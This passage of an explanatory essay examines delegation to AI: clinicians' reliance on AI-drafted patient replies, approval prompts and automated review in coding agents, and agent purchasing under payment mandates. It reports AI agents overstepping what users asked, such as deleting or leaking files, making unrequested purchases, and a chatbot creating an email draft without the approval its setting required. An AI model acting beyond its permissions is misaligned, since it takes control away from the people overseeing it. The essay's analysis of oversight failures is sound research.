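The drafts did not save a measurable amount of time. Replies took about 12 seconds longer on average than before the pilot, a difference that could be due to chance. But clinicians' ratings of their mental workload fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale. Fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys and the study had no comparison group, so the drafts may not have caused the whole fall. If the improvement is real, drafts could be useful for making replies less tiring to write, even if they don't save time.

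Later studies in live inboxes have also mostly found low use. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. Refining the instructions to the AI raised use from 12% to 20%, which suggests that draft quality had limited use. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that staff never answered, which gave them text to review when they didn't need to write anything. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports similarly low use across hospital pilots, along with inconsistent time savings and a need to edit nearly every draft.

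Clinicians have good reasons to reject many drafts. The AI in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, an analysis of drafts for primary care, had access to patients' medications but not their visit notes. Reviewers found shortcomings in how its drafts conveyed information in 40% of general messages and 53% of clerical ones. Some physicians surveyed for *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* complained of an "overly nice" tone and too many recommendations to book an appointment, while others liked the empathy. Researchers who compared AI drafts with real replies at Dartmouth Health concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

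Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, found higher use at a Dutch hospital, where 100 clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies. These clinicians had chosen to take an online course to get access, so they may have been keener than most. Of the replies that began from a draft, only 43% (about a quarter of all replies) matched at least 10% of its text.

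That cut-off may understate the drafts' influence. By another measure, replies below it still had a median word overlap of 58% with the draft, compared with 16% for replies that began blank. So the share of replies that drew on the draft could be between a quarter and 58%. The table gives median times in seconds. Because these are medians, each row's total differs from the sum of its parts.

| How the clinician wrote the reply | Replies | Time before starting | Writing time | Total time |
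|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 390 | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| From the draft, matching less than 10% of it | 302 | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| From the draft, matching 10% or more | 227 | 53 | 74 | 153 |

Clinicians who used the draft spent less time writing but more time before they started, probably because they had more to read. They took longest when they started from a draft and then replaced most of it. Clinicians chose how to start each reply, so harder questions could explain some of these differences. Replies that kept much of the draft were longer, with a median of 54 words compared with 34 for replies started from a blank page. The draft may have changed the length of replies without changing how long clinicians spent on them.

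### Mistakes that clinicians leave in

Biro and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to test whether 20 primary care physicians would correct mistakes in AI drafts. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained mistakes. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of the study, reports that the physicians failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each mistake was missed by at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that some of the mistakes had serious safety implications.

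Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, although more than a fifth of the drafts had been faulty. This fits the explanation that people skip checking because they underestimate p. But no real patient could be harmed in the simulation, which lowers L and may have made the physicians less careful than usual. They may also have edited the wording of a faulty draft without fixing the mistake, so an edited reply doesn't prove that anyone checked the facts.

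*For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites evidence that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. In one simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note.

People who regularly see mistakes seem to check more, though habits differ. The survey in *Ambient AI in primary care* included 141 British family doctors who use AI to write up consultations. Of these doctors, 44% reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. Nearly all of the documentation was corrected by 41%, and a tenth or less by 16%. These doctors had been at the consultation, so they could compare the note with their memory. A doctor answering a message about a patient she last saw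 a year ago has to open the record to make a similar check.

### Low use alongside weak checking

Doctors can reject four drafts in five and still miss most of the mistakes in a simulation, because deciding whether to use a draft and checking it for mistakes are separate judgements. A doctor can reject a draft at a glance because it is too long, sounds wrong or doesn't answer the question. To find a wrong dose in a well-written reply, she has to compare it with the patient's record.

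Rejecting poor drafts could make the remaining ones seem safer than they are. Suppose a doctor rejects 80 of 100 drafts as plainly unsuitable and keeps the 20 that look fine, but three of those 20 contain a hidden mistake. She has seen nothing to suggest that 15% of the drafts she kept are wrong. If she also judges accuracy by fluency, she will underestimate p, the chance of error, for the drafts she uses.

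How the software offers a draft should also matter. A clinician who has to click one button for the draft or another for a blank reply is making something close to an active choice. When the reply box already contains the draft, the draft is the default, and the clinician has to delete it to start afresh. The low use at Stanford is therefore weak evidence about software that fills in the box. A draft should also have more influence when the user has no answer ready. Doctors usually know roughly what they want to tell a patient, whereas many participants in the essay experiments may have had no firm view.

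Low use still limits the harm from poor checking. Suppose that one in ten of the drafts clinicians use contains a mistake and that clinicians miss two-thirds of these mistakes. Out of 1,000 replies with a draft available, about 13 would go out with a mistake from the AI if clinicians used 20% of drafts, and about 39 if they used 58%. A hospital that gets clinicians to use more drafts by improving their tone, but not their accuracy, could therefore send patients more mistakes.

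### Suggested code

Programming tools commonly show suggested code at the cursor, and the programmer presses a key to accept it. Programmers can check some of this code more easily than a doctor can check advice, because they can run it. Suppose a tool suggests code that looks up a customer's order. A misspelled variable name may make the program fail at once, and the programmer will fix it. But if the code doesn't check that the customer is allowed to see that order, it may still work whenever the programmer tests it with their own account.

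Under the checking rule, c is close to zero for the misspelling but could be half an hour for the missing security check. Passing the tests may make the programmer think both kinds of mistake are less likely, even though the tests covered only one. As with clinical drafts, the mistakes that survive will tend to be hard to see.

The share of suggestions that programmers accept is a poor measure of how much they delegate. Some accept a suggestion so they can read it in place, then delete most of it. Others reject the suggested text but copy its approach. A better measure would compare accepted code with what remains in the product a month later, and record whether anyone changed its logic or only its layout. AI agents that edit many files at once also raise the question of what the programmer is approving.

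### Evidence that the draft decided the content

A final reply can closely match a draft even if the draft didn't determine what the user wrote. A doctor might choose a draft because it contains the advice she already planned to give. Researchers can test the effect of drafts, like that of default settings, by comparing similar people who are given different defaults. They could give half of a group of doctors a draft recommending an appointment and the other half a draft recommending a week's wait. If the first half recommended appointments much more often, the draft must have determined the advice in many of the replies.

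Jakesch and colleagues' experiment had this kind of design, so it is good evidence of influence. It can't show that the influence was unwelcome, because a writer might be glad to be given an argument they hadn't considered.

Researchers can also record people's answers before showing them the AI's. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. A hospital could ask a random sample of doctors to note their advice in a few words before the AI draft appears. This would probably underestimate the draft's usual effect on their advice, since people who have committed to an answer may defend it.

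Planting mistakes in drafts, as Biro and colleagues did in a simulation, is the most direct way to test whether a draft leads users to accept something they don't want. On reflection, a doctor might endorse a longer reply or a warmer tone, but not a wrong dose. Hospitals could repeat the test in live inboxes with minor mistakes, such as the wrong opening hours for a clinic, and have a second person correct each reply before the patient receives it.

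## Approval prompts and autonomy settings in AI agents

A coding agent can edit files, run commands and fetch material from the internet by itself. Before some of these actions, it shows a permission prompt asking the user to approve the action. The permission mode determines which actions need approval. Requiring approval for every action keeps the user in control but means they have to answer a prompt each time.

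### Permission modes in coding agents

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, offers several ways to handle permissions. The company's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* compares them by how much protection they give and how much work they create.

| Mode | What happens before the agent acts | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Asking each time | The agent waits for approval to run a command or change a file | Answer every prompt |
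| "Don't ask again" rules | The agent skips the prompt for kinds of action the user has allowed | Decide once for each kind |
| Sandbox | The agent works in an isolated part of the computer | Set up access whenever the agent needs something new |
| Automated review | A second AI model checks riskier actions and can block them | Answer an occasional question after a block |
| Prompts off | Nothing | Nothing |

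Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval each time by default. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares six coding agents' default settings for changing files in the user's project with built-in tools. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked first, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not. Two programmers with the same preferences could therefore start out delegating different amounts because they had installed different products.

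### A default that takes effort to keep

A programmer who keeps the default setting, in which the agent asks for approval, has to answer prompts all day, whereas an employee who keeps a pension default has nothing to do on payday. At 100 prompts a day and 5 seconds each, answering them takes more than 8 minutes a day, or about 30 hours over 220 working days. If turning the prompts off takes 30 seconds, the programmer gets those 30 seconds back after skipping six prompts.

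In the switching-cost model, each prompt adds to the gain from leaving this default if answering it costs the user more (c) than being asked is worth (w). Leaving is worthwhile once n × (c − w) is greater than the switching cost, k, where n is the number of prompts. With c = 5, w = 4 and k = 30, that happens after 30 prompts, so even someone who values being asked almost as much as it costs has reason to leave on the first day. With w = 6, the user has no reason to leave, however easy leaving is.

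Inattention and procrastination should be weak reasons for users to keep the default approval setting, as with other settings that people encounter many times a day, because each prompt reminds the user of the setting and may include a "don't ask again" option.

Five seconds may be too low an estimate for prompts that people read. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. The 34 people who had to approve all 18 actions spent an average of 142 seconds on them, or about 8 seconds each. Another 44 saw only the ten actions that an automated review passed on to them, but still spent 120 seconds. Time fell less than the number of prompts, perhaps because the remaining decisions were harder.

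Approval prompts interrupt the user's other work, and the agent can't continue until the user responds. A programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that being asked defeats the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

### How many users left the default

The most detailed usage figures come from Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

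In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written their own rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

The 62% is a generous count of people who left the default, since it includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once. The other 38% of users had done neither of the things it counts, so the default of asking still held for a sizeable minority. The 25% is a share of sessions, not people, so heavy users have more influence on it. Still, far fewer people kept the default than one would expect from the consent figures for organ donation.

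Users also give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports figures from a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which the agent never asks for permission, about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. The longest stretches of work without a pause also grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

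Anthropic described the shift to auto-approval as a "steady accumulation of trust". The effort of answering prompts would produce much the same pattern, because someone who has answered thousands of them has more reason to turn them off. People who complete 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually heavy users and may have wanted more autonomy from the start. In a passage reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic similarly acknowledged that, because the default required approval for each action, part of the change may reflect users adjusting the product to their preferences as they got to know it.

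Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, though The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase as small. Users who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing, so they rarely need to interrupt it. Once they turn off the prompts, interrupting is the main way to stop it. Some users who stopped approving actions in advance therefore seem to have watched the work instead, which keeps them in control only if they notice a problem in time.

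### Whether people read what they approve

A 97% approval rate doesn't show that users are careless, because if 98 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 98 of them. Anthropic's finding that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval is better evidence, since it shows that they are willing to say no. But a plan gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject one to improve it, so the two rates don't measure attention alone.

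Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Automated review blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused six that automated review allowed, and both missed the remaining 110.

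Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so, like the physicians who missed mistakes in simulated drafts, they had little to lose if something went wrong. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and may have concentrated on the coding. Programmers protecting their own files would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But even four times that rate would be only 54%, well below the rate for automated review.

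People did much better in Yan's experiment. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, and people asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of these. Some of the approvals may have reflected what people wanted. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but helpful. Excluding that action, they blocked 68%.

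Yan's 18 prompts described each action and its consequences in plain language. Anthropic's testers saw possibly dozens of commands, only one of them dangerous. The people, tasks and risks also differed, so comparing the two studies can't show the benefit of better wording. The comparison does suggest that 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on how well people can review an agent's actions.

Evidence from real accidents also suggests that poor wording is one of the problems. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that destroyed or leaked files or could be misused to do so. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). A prompt might show a routine command for building a program but not which files the command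 will read or change, so reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't reveal the danger.

These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people are more likely to report a spectacular accident than a minor one, and nobody files a report when a prompt prevents harm. Review was also not the most common factor. Weaknesses in the agents' built-in protections contributed to the incidents in 218 of the reports, and mistakes by the AI model contributed to those in 168.

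### Why practitioners approve

Salerno and colleagues, who had no part in building these products, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. 33.6% also said they had become less careful over time.

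Most respondents (57.0%) were more likely to grant a request if they trusted the tool or the company behind it. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another found careful reading exhausting, and others approved without much thought because they had a deadline. Because people approve requests for such different reasons, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference.

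Practitioners also described limits that a high approval rate doesn't show. Most (76.6%) checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data. Some (22.4%) refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. Many people therefore seem to want to decide only about a few kinds of action.

The survey relied on volunteers from professional networks and online forums, who may care about permissions more than most people do. It also recorded what people said they do. Nearly half reported reading carefully, yet fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers caught a dangerous command. The two groups aren't directly comparable, but people probably overestimate how closely they read.

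Under the same rule as for checking AI drafts, someone who barely reads the prompts can have a good reason to turn them off. Suppose one command in 1,000 would cause damage that takes two hours to repair. A reviewer who catches every such command saves an average of 7.2 seconds of repair work per prompt, which is more than the 5 seconds it takes to answer. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of them saves only about 1 second, so the prompts take more time than they save, though this reviewer might still want an effective check.

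Switching away from the default of asking for approval is therefore weak evidence that people wanted less control, because they had few options and the intermediate ones were not very good. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could neither inspect nor adjust much. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 56.1% wanted finer control over what an agent could do or use. People who wanted that control may have turned prompts off because the product didn't offer it.

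The fact that users keep the default of being asked for approval is also weak evidence that they have control. Michael and Roesner saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". The software had determined on its own that no approval was necessary, and it didn't notify the user. They conclude that asking by default can make users think they have more control than they do.

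### From asking to automated review

Anthropic introduced automated review, which it calls auto mode, in March 2026. Help Net Security reported in *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) that it was at first an option on Team plans that an administrator had to approve. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual paid plans and Team plans, as Hall confirmed that day in *PSA* (2026). Large organisations and customers of cloud services still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. On 22 October the company announced that most Claude apps would follow a week later, including apps for people who don't write code.

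In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without a check. A second AI model reviews riskier actions, such as most shell commands. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so persuasive reasoning from the agent can't influence it. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

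The main argument for the change is that automated review catches more than a typical user does. Besides the tester study, Anthropic cites real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. It found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

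Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in how risky their work was. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 in auto mode. Manual approval would then have 0.63 seriously harmful sessions per 1,000 and auto mode 0.72, reversing the order shown by the percentages. Anthropic's post gives no flagging rates, so this comparison adds little to the tester study.

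Automated review also makes mistakes. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the reviewing model let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Its August post still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

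Anthropic has a commercial interest in the new default. It says auto mode makes its newest models more practical for tasks that run for hours, and that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it complete about 25% more code changes. The company also designed the tests, paid for them and chose which results to publish. However, some of its choices cost it money, such as no longer charging subscribers for the extra computing that the review requires. Auto mode would also add a check to the quarter of sessions that had started with prompts off.

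But the change did not automatically move the people in those sessions. Users who had never set a default got a notice, and their new sessions started in auto mode. Those who had set a different default either saw no change or got a one-time prompt asking whether to switch. Users who liked being asked for approval had no reason to touch the setting, because the product already asked them. Anthropic therefore treated them like people who had never thought about it, while users who had made prompts-off their default could keep it.

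Users can easily switch back with a keyboard shortcut, but they then have to answer prompts again, which took more than 8 minutes a day in the earlier example. Auto mode takes almost no effort to keep, so far more users will probably stay with it than stayed with the old default, even if their preferences haven't changed. Those who stay may approve of auto mode or may never have considered it, whereas a user who goes back to answering 100 prompts a day almost certainly wants to be asked.

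## Payment friction and purchases by AI agents

When people shop for themselves, they see the price and make the payment. An AI agent can do both for them. If the act of paying restrains spending, people who let an agent pay may buy more than they would have bought themselves.

### Why paying might restrain spending

In standard economics, the cost of a purchase is whatever else the buyer could have done with the money. Prelec and Loewenstein (1998), in *The Red and the Black*, argued that buyers also feel an immediate "pain of paying", which can reduce their enjoyment of what they bought. Their example is a taxi passenger who enjoys the ride less because the meter is ticking.

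The strength of this feeling should depend on how closely people connect the payment with the purchase. A buyer hands over cash when receiving the goods, but a credit card bill comes weeks later and covers many purchases at once. Prelec (2009) suggests in *Consumer Behavior and the Future of Consumer Payments* that the pain supports self-control. The benefit of a purchase is immediate and obvious, but the buyer may not yet have thought of what else the money could buy.

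The pain of paying is a crude restraint, though. Prelec cites a large survey in which more people said they spent too little than too much. Removing the pain might therefore help people who deny themselves things they can afford and harm those who already overspend.

People sometimes arrange their payments to avoid thinking about cost. When asked about a $1,200 holiday, 63% of people preferred to pay in instalments before the trip rather than after it, even though they would lose interest on the money. For a washer and dryer at the same price, 76% preferred to pay after delivery. Prelec's explanation is that a holiday feels free once it is paid for, and that people care less about protecting their enjoyment of a washing machine. Giving an agent a budget in advance could have a similar effect, because the user accepts the cost before the agent buys anything.

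### Evidence from cards and cash

The best-known experiment is Prelec and Simester's *Always Leave Home Without It* (2001). Business students submitted sealed bids for tickets to a sold-out basketball game. The winner paid the second-highest bid, so nobody could gain by bidding less than the tickets were worth to them. Half the students had to pay in cash within 24 hours and half by credit card, and neither group knew about the other.

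The median bid was $25 in cash and $41 by card. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the averages as $29 and $61. Prelec's later chapter gives the cash average as $20, but it also says the card bids were twice as high, which fits $29. A shortage of cash could explain the gap only if students would have paid about $2 by card to get $1 in cash, which Prelec does not find credible.

The effect disappeared when the prize was a $175 restaurant gift certificate. Prelec thinks the payment method matters more when buyers have no clear market price to guide them. He also points out that the auction doesn't show which group made the mistake, since the students paying in cash may have bid less than the game was worth to them.

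The average effect across many studies is much smaller. Schomburgk, Belli and Hoffmann (2024), in *Less cash, more splash?*, combined 392 results from 71 papers. On average, people spent 0.135 standard deviations more with cashless methods than with cash (95% interval 0.068 to 0.203). That is about a fifth of the average effect that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for defaults. Less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias, but this tendency was not significant at the 5% level.

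The effect also seems to be shrinking, by about 0.006 standard deviations a year (95% interval 0.001 to 0.012). At that rate, it would fall by 0.12 over 20 years, which is most of the average effect. People may have become used to paying without cash, but studies from different decades also differ in ways that the researchers couldn't fully adjust for.

The results did not support two of the theory's predictions. Methods that delay payment, such as credit cards, had no larger effect on average than those that take the money at once. The theory also predicts that less visible methods, such as paying by phone, have a larger effect than cards, but their estimated effect was somewhat smaller (0.174 compared with 0.247). This difference could be due to chance.

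The evidence therefore supports the claim that people spend slightly more when they don't use cash, but not that they spend more with each further step away from it. Someone who now lets an agent pay probably used a stored card before, so the difference between cash and cards is a poor guide to how their spending will change. The studies of one-click buying are a closer comparison because they concern people who already shopped online.

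### Where the person decides in an agent's purchase

Suppose a user wants running shoes for under $100. The agent might need approval for each purchase, work within a standing budget, or have open authority to buy what it thinks the user needs.

| Step | Approval of each purchase | Standing budget | Open authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The user asks for shoes | The user sets the kind of goods, a price limit and an end date | The user asks the agent to keep them supplied with running gear |
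| Search | The agent compares shops | The agent compares shops | The agent decides when to look and compares shops |
| Selection | The agent proposes a pair | The agent picks a pair within the limits | The agent picks what to buy and how much to spend |
| Authorisation | The user approves the final basket | The user approved the limits earlier, and the agent approves the basket | The agent approves the basket |
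| Payment | The software pays after the user approves | The software pays without asking again | The software pays without asking |
| Return | The user decides | The user decides, if they notice the purchase in time | The user decides, if they notice the purchase in time |

If the user must approve each purchase, they still see the price just before paying, so whatever restraint comes from paying should mostly remain. But an agent shopping for shoes has already narrowed hundreds of pairs to one. Prelec thinks people are typically better at choosing among items than at judging whether any of them is worth its price. The agent does the choosing and leaves the user with the harder judgement. A user who receives many proposals may also start approving them without reading them, as many users of coding agents do.

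A standing budget separates the user's decision to spend from the agent's purchases. The user may set a limit on Monday and learn on Friday what the agent bought. The limit can also be a default. If an app fills in $200, some users will accept that amount without thinking about how much they want to spend.

Under open authority, the return may be the user's first real decision about the shoes. By then, keeping them is the default.

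### Payment mandates and agent checkout

Online payment systems are generally designed for a person to click "buy". In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by agents. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

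AP2 replaces the click with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the agent is authorized to do. The merchant receives a Checkout Mandate covering the goods, and the companies that handle the payment receive a Payment Mandate covering the money. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of purchase.

If the user is present, the agent assembles a basket, the merchant signs the basket to confirm that it will fulfil the order, and the user approves the final basket and payment method. If the user will be absent, they give approval in advance. The agent has to state how it has interpreted the request, and the user confirms this, for example with a fingerprint. The user then signs open mandates that set conditions, such as two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it signs closed mandates for that purchase.

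AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* adds several safeguards:

- **Approval screen:** It must run on ordinary code, not a language model.
- **Checks:** The merchant and payment companies must also use ordinary code to check that the purchase meets the user's conditions.
- **Expiry:** An open mandate should expire as soon as the task allows, though this is a recommendation and not a requirement.
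- **Reuse:** An agent may not present another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the last one, which stops it from approving several baskets under the same authority.

A merchant that is unsure what the user wants can also require the user to return and confirm. The specification sets no standard spending limit, so the limit depends on the user and on what the app suggests. The reuse rule suits a single errand better than a monthly grocery allowance.

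These rules make it harder for an agent to exceed its authority, but a signature doesn't show that the user thought about the limit. The company that makes the agent may also provide the approval screen, and so choose which amount appears first. Payment companies and merchants can accept mandates signed by a trusted agent provider instead of the user. Merchants may send the agent offers for extra or more expensive goods, which the agent should present to the user. Checkout through an agent can therefore include much of the selling found in ordinary online shops.

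The rules are still changing. AP2 originally used an Intent Mandate for the user's conditions and a Cart Mandate for the final basket, but version 0.2 replaced both. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passwordless sign-in. The unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol Blog reports that FIDO received AP2 in May 2026 together with Verifiable Intent, a related scheme that Mastercard developed with Google. The blog also reports that Visa connected its own agent payments to ChatGPT in June.

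OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) but has since withdrawn it. The feature used a standard OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe, and it let Americans buy from US Etsy sellers without leaving the chat. Users still had to confirm their delivery details and pay for each order, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026), so ChatGPT had no standing budget or open authority to spend.

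About six months later, OpenAI scaled the feature back after what Modern Retail calls "lackluster results". The Keyword quotes OpenAI as saying that the first version lacked flexibility and that merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI focused on helping people find products. Removing the steps between a recommendation and a purchase was evidently not enough to make the feature succeed. But few merchants took part, so its failure is weak evidence of whether people want agents to make purchases for them.

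### Agents respond to nudges too

An agent that shops on an ordinary website encounters preselected options and "most popular" labels that companies designed to influence people. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) tested how such designs affect language models by giving eight models a game that people had played in an earlier study. Each basket contained hidden numbers of prizes, and players could spend points to reveal some of them before choosing a basket. In half of the rounds that tested defaults, the game offered a default basket, which players could accept or decline.

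The models were much more susceptible than people to the default, suggestions and highlighted information. Asking them to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human play, did not solve the problem. When the default was offered, four of the models had exactly the same average score, 179.54 points, as would happen if all four accepted the default every time.

Accepting the default was usually a good idea because it was the basket with the most prizes. The default raised people's average score from 161 to 175, and GPT-4o Mini's from 143 to 180. A strong response to defaults can therefore help the user when the default is good, but a shop has reason to preselect whatever earns it the most.

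The eight models are now old. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth et al., 2026) tested six newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a simulated online grocery shop. Each of 3,600 agents chose one product from each of six categories. Some saw an ordinary shop, some saw a default, and others saw a cue designed to exert social influence.

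Both designs changed what the agents bought. With more reasoning, the agents were less influenced by defaults but more influenced by the social cue. The first change occurred mainly in larger models and the second mainly in smaller ones. Paying for a model that thinks longer therefore doesn't reliably protect a shopper. The researchers adapted an earlier experiment with people but tested only agents, so their results are weaker evidence than Cherep and colleagues' that agents are easier to influence than people.

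When someone delegates a purchase to an AI agent, the shop's choice architecture can influence the agent instead of the buyer. Suppose a shop preselects $9 of delivery insurance on a pair of $85 running shoes. A careful buyer might remove it. If the agent leaves it in, the total is $94, which would pass a check against the user's $100 limit. If the user later sees only "running shoes, $94", they won't know that they could have declined the insurance.

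The influence could also become more uniform. People differ in which designs affect them, but millions of users might rely on the same model. A shop that found a label effective on that model could influence all of their purchases at once. No experiment here tested this, and the model's makers could respond by training it to ignore the label.

### Whether an agent could spend better than its user

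Agents also have advantages as shoppers. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that agents can compare many offers with little effort and keep looking for a better one without getting tired. Friction that wears people down should matter less to an agent, which could visit twenty shops to save $5 or work through a long cancellation process. An agent that sometimes accepts preselected extras might still save its user more on the price than the extras cost.

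A budget could also restrain spending more reliably than the pain of paying. If the payment company's software rejects any purchase above the limit, the agent can't exceed it, even if a label on a website persuades it to try. Prelec thinks people want a way to pay that lets them enjoy what they buy as if it were free while keeping their spending under control, and a budget would give the user some of this.

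However, a spending limit has no effect until spending reaches it. A user who usually spends $150 a month on clothes might set a limit of $300 so that the agent never has to stop. The agent could then double her spending without exceeding the limit. A tighter limit prevents this but interrupts her more often, which gives her a reason to raise it.

Easier searching may also lead people to buy more. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make it worthwhile to do many tasks that people wouldn't otherwise attempt. They count this as a benefit, and it often will be, but some of those tasks end in a purchase. They also expect people to let agents make some decisions even when the results are only about as good as their own, or worse, because it saves so much effort. A user who knowingly accepts slightly worse shoes to avoid an hour of shopping has not made a mistake.

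How well an agent chooses also depends on how easily the user can explain what they want. Shahidi and colleagues contrast a house seller, who mainly cares about price and speed, with a buyer, who has many preferences and may be unable to put them all into words. By the same reasoning, an agent should do better at buying printer ink than at buying a coat.

### The missing experiment on spending

No published experiment appears to have measured how much people spend when an agent pays. In the card and cash studies, people made their own payments, and in the nudge experiments, agents made choices without spending a real user's money.

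A suitable experiment would randomly divide people into four groups and follow their real purchases for several months. One group would shop for themselves, and another would approve each purchase that an agent proposed. In the other two groups, the agent would buy within a standing budget, with one group told the price after every purchase and the other told only a monthly total. If the group told only the monthly total spent more than the group told each price, that would suggest that regularly seeing prices restrains spending even when an agent does the buying.

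The researchers would need to record prices and quantities separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who shop for themselves buy 10 items at an average of $20, while those with an agent buy 13 similar items at an average of $18. Those with an agent pay 10% less per item but spend 17% more in total, $234 rather than $200. A company could truthfully advertise the saving on each item while its customers spent more overall.

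With users' consent, the researchers could use bank records to check whether the agent had added purchases or only replaced ones that people would have made elsewhere. They could also vary the app's default budget, suggesting $150 to some users and $300 to others. If spending were higher among users given the higher default, the default would partly determine how much people spent.

To find out whether people wanted the extra purchases, the researchers could list everything bought that month, with prices, and offer an equally easy refund on each item. Refunds wouldn't capture regret over things people had already used up, and some people would keep an item just because they now owned it. If the agent's effect on spending were as small as the average difference between cash and cashless payment, a two-group comparison would need about 860 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting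 it.

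## Defaults that an AI system sets about its own role

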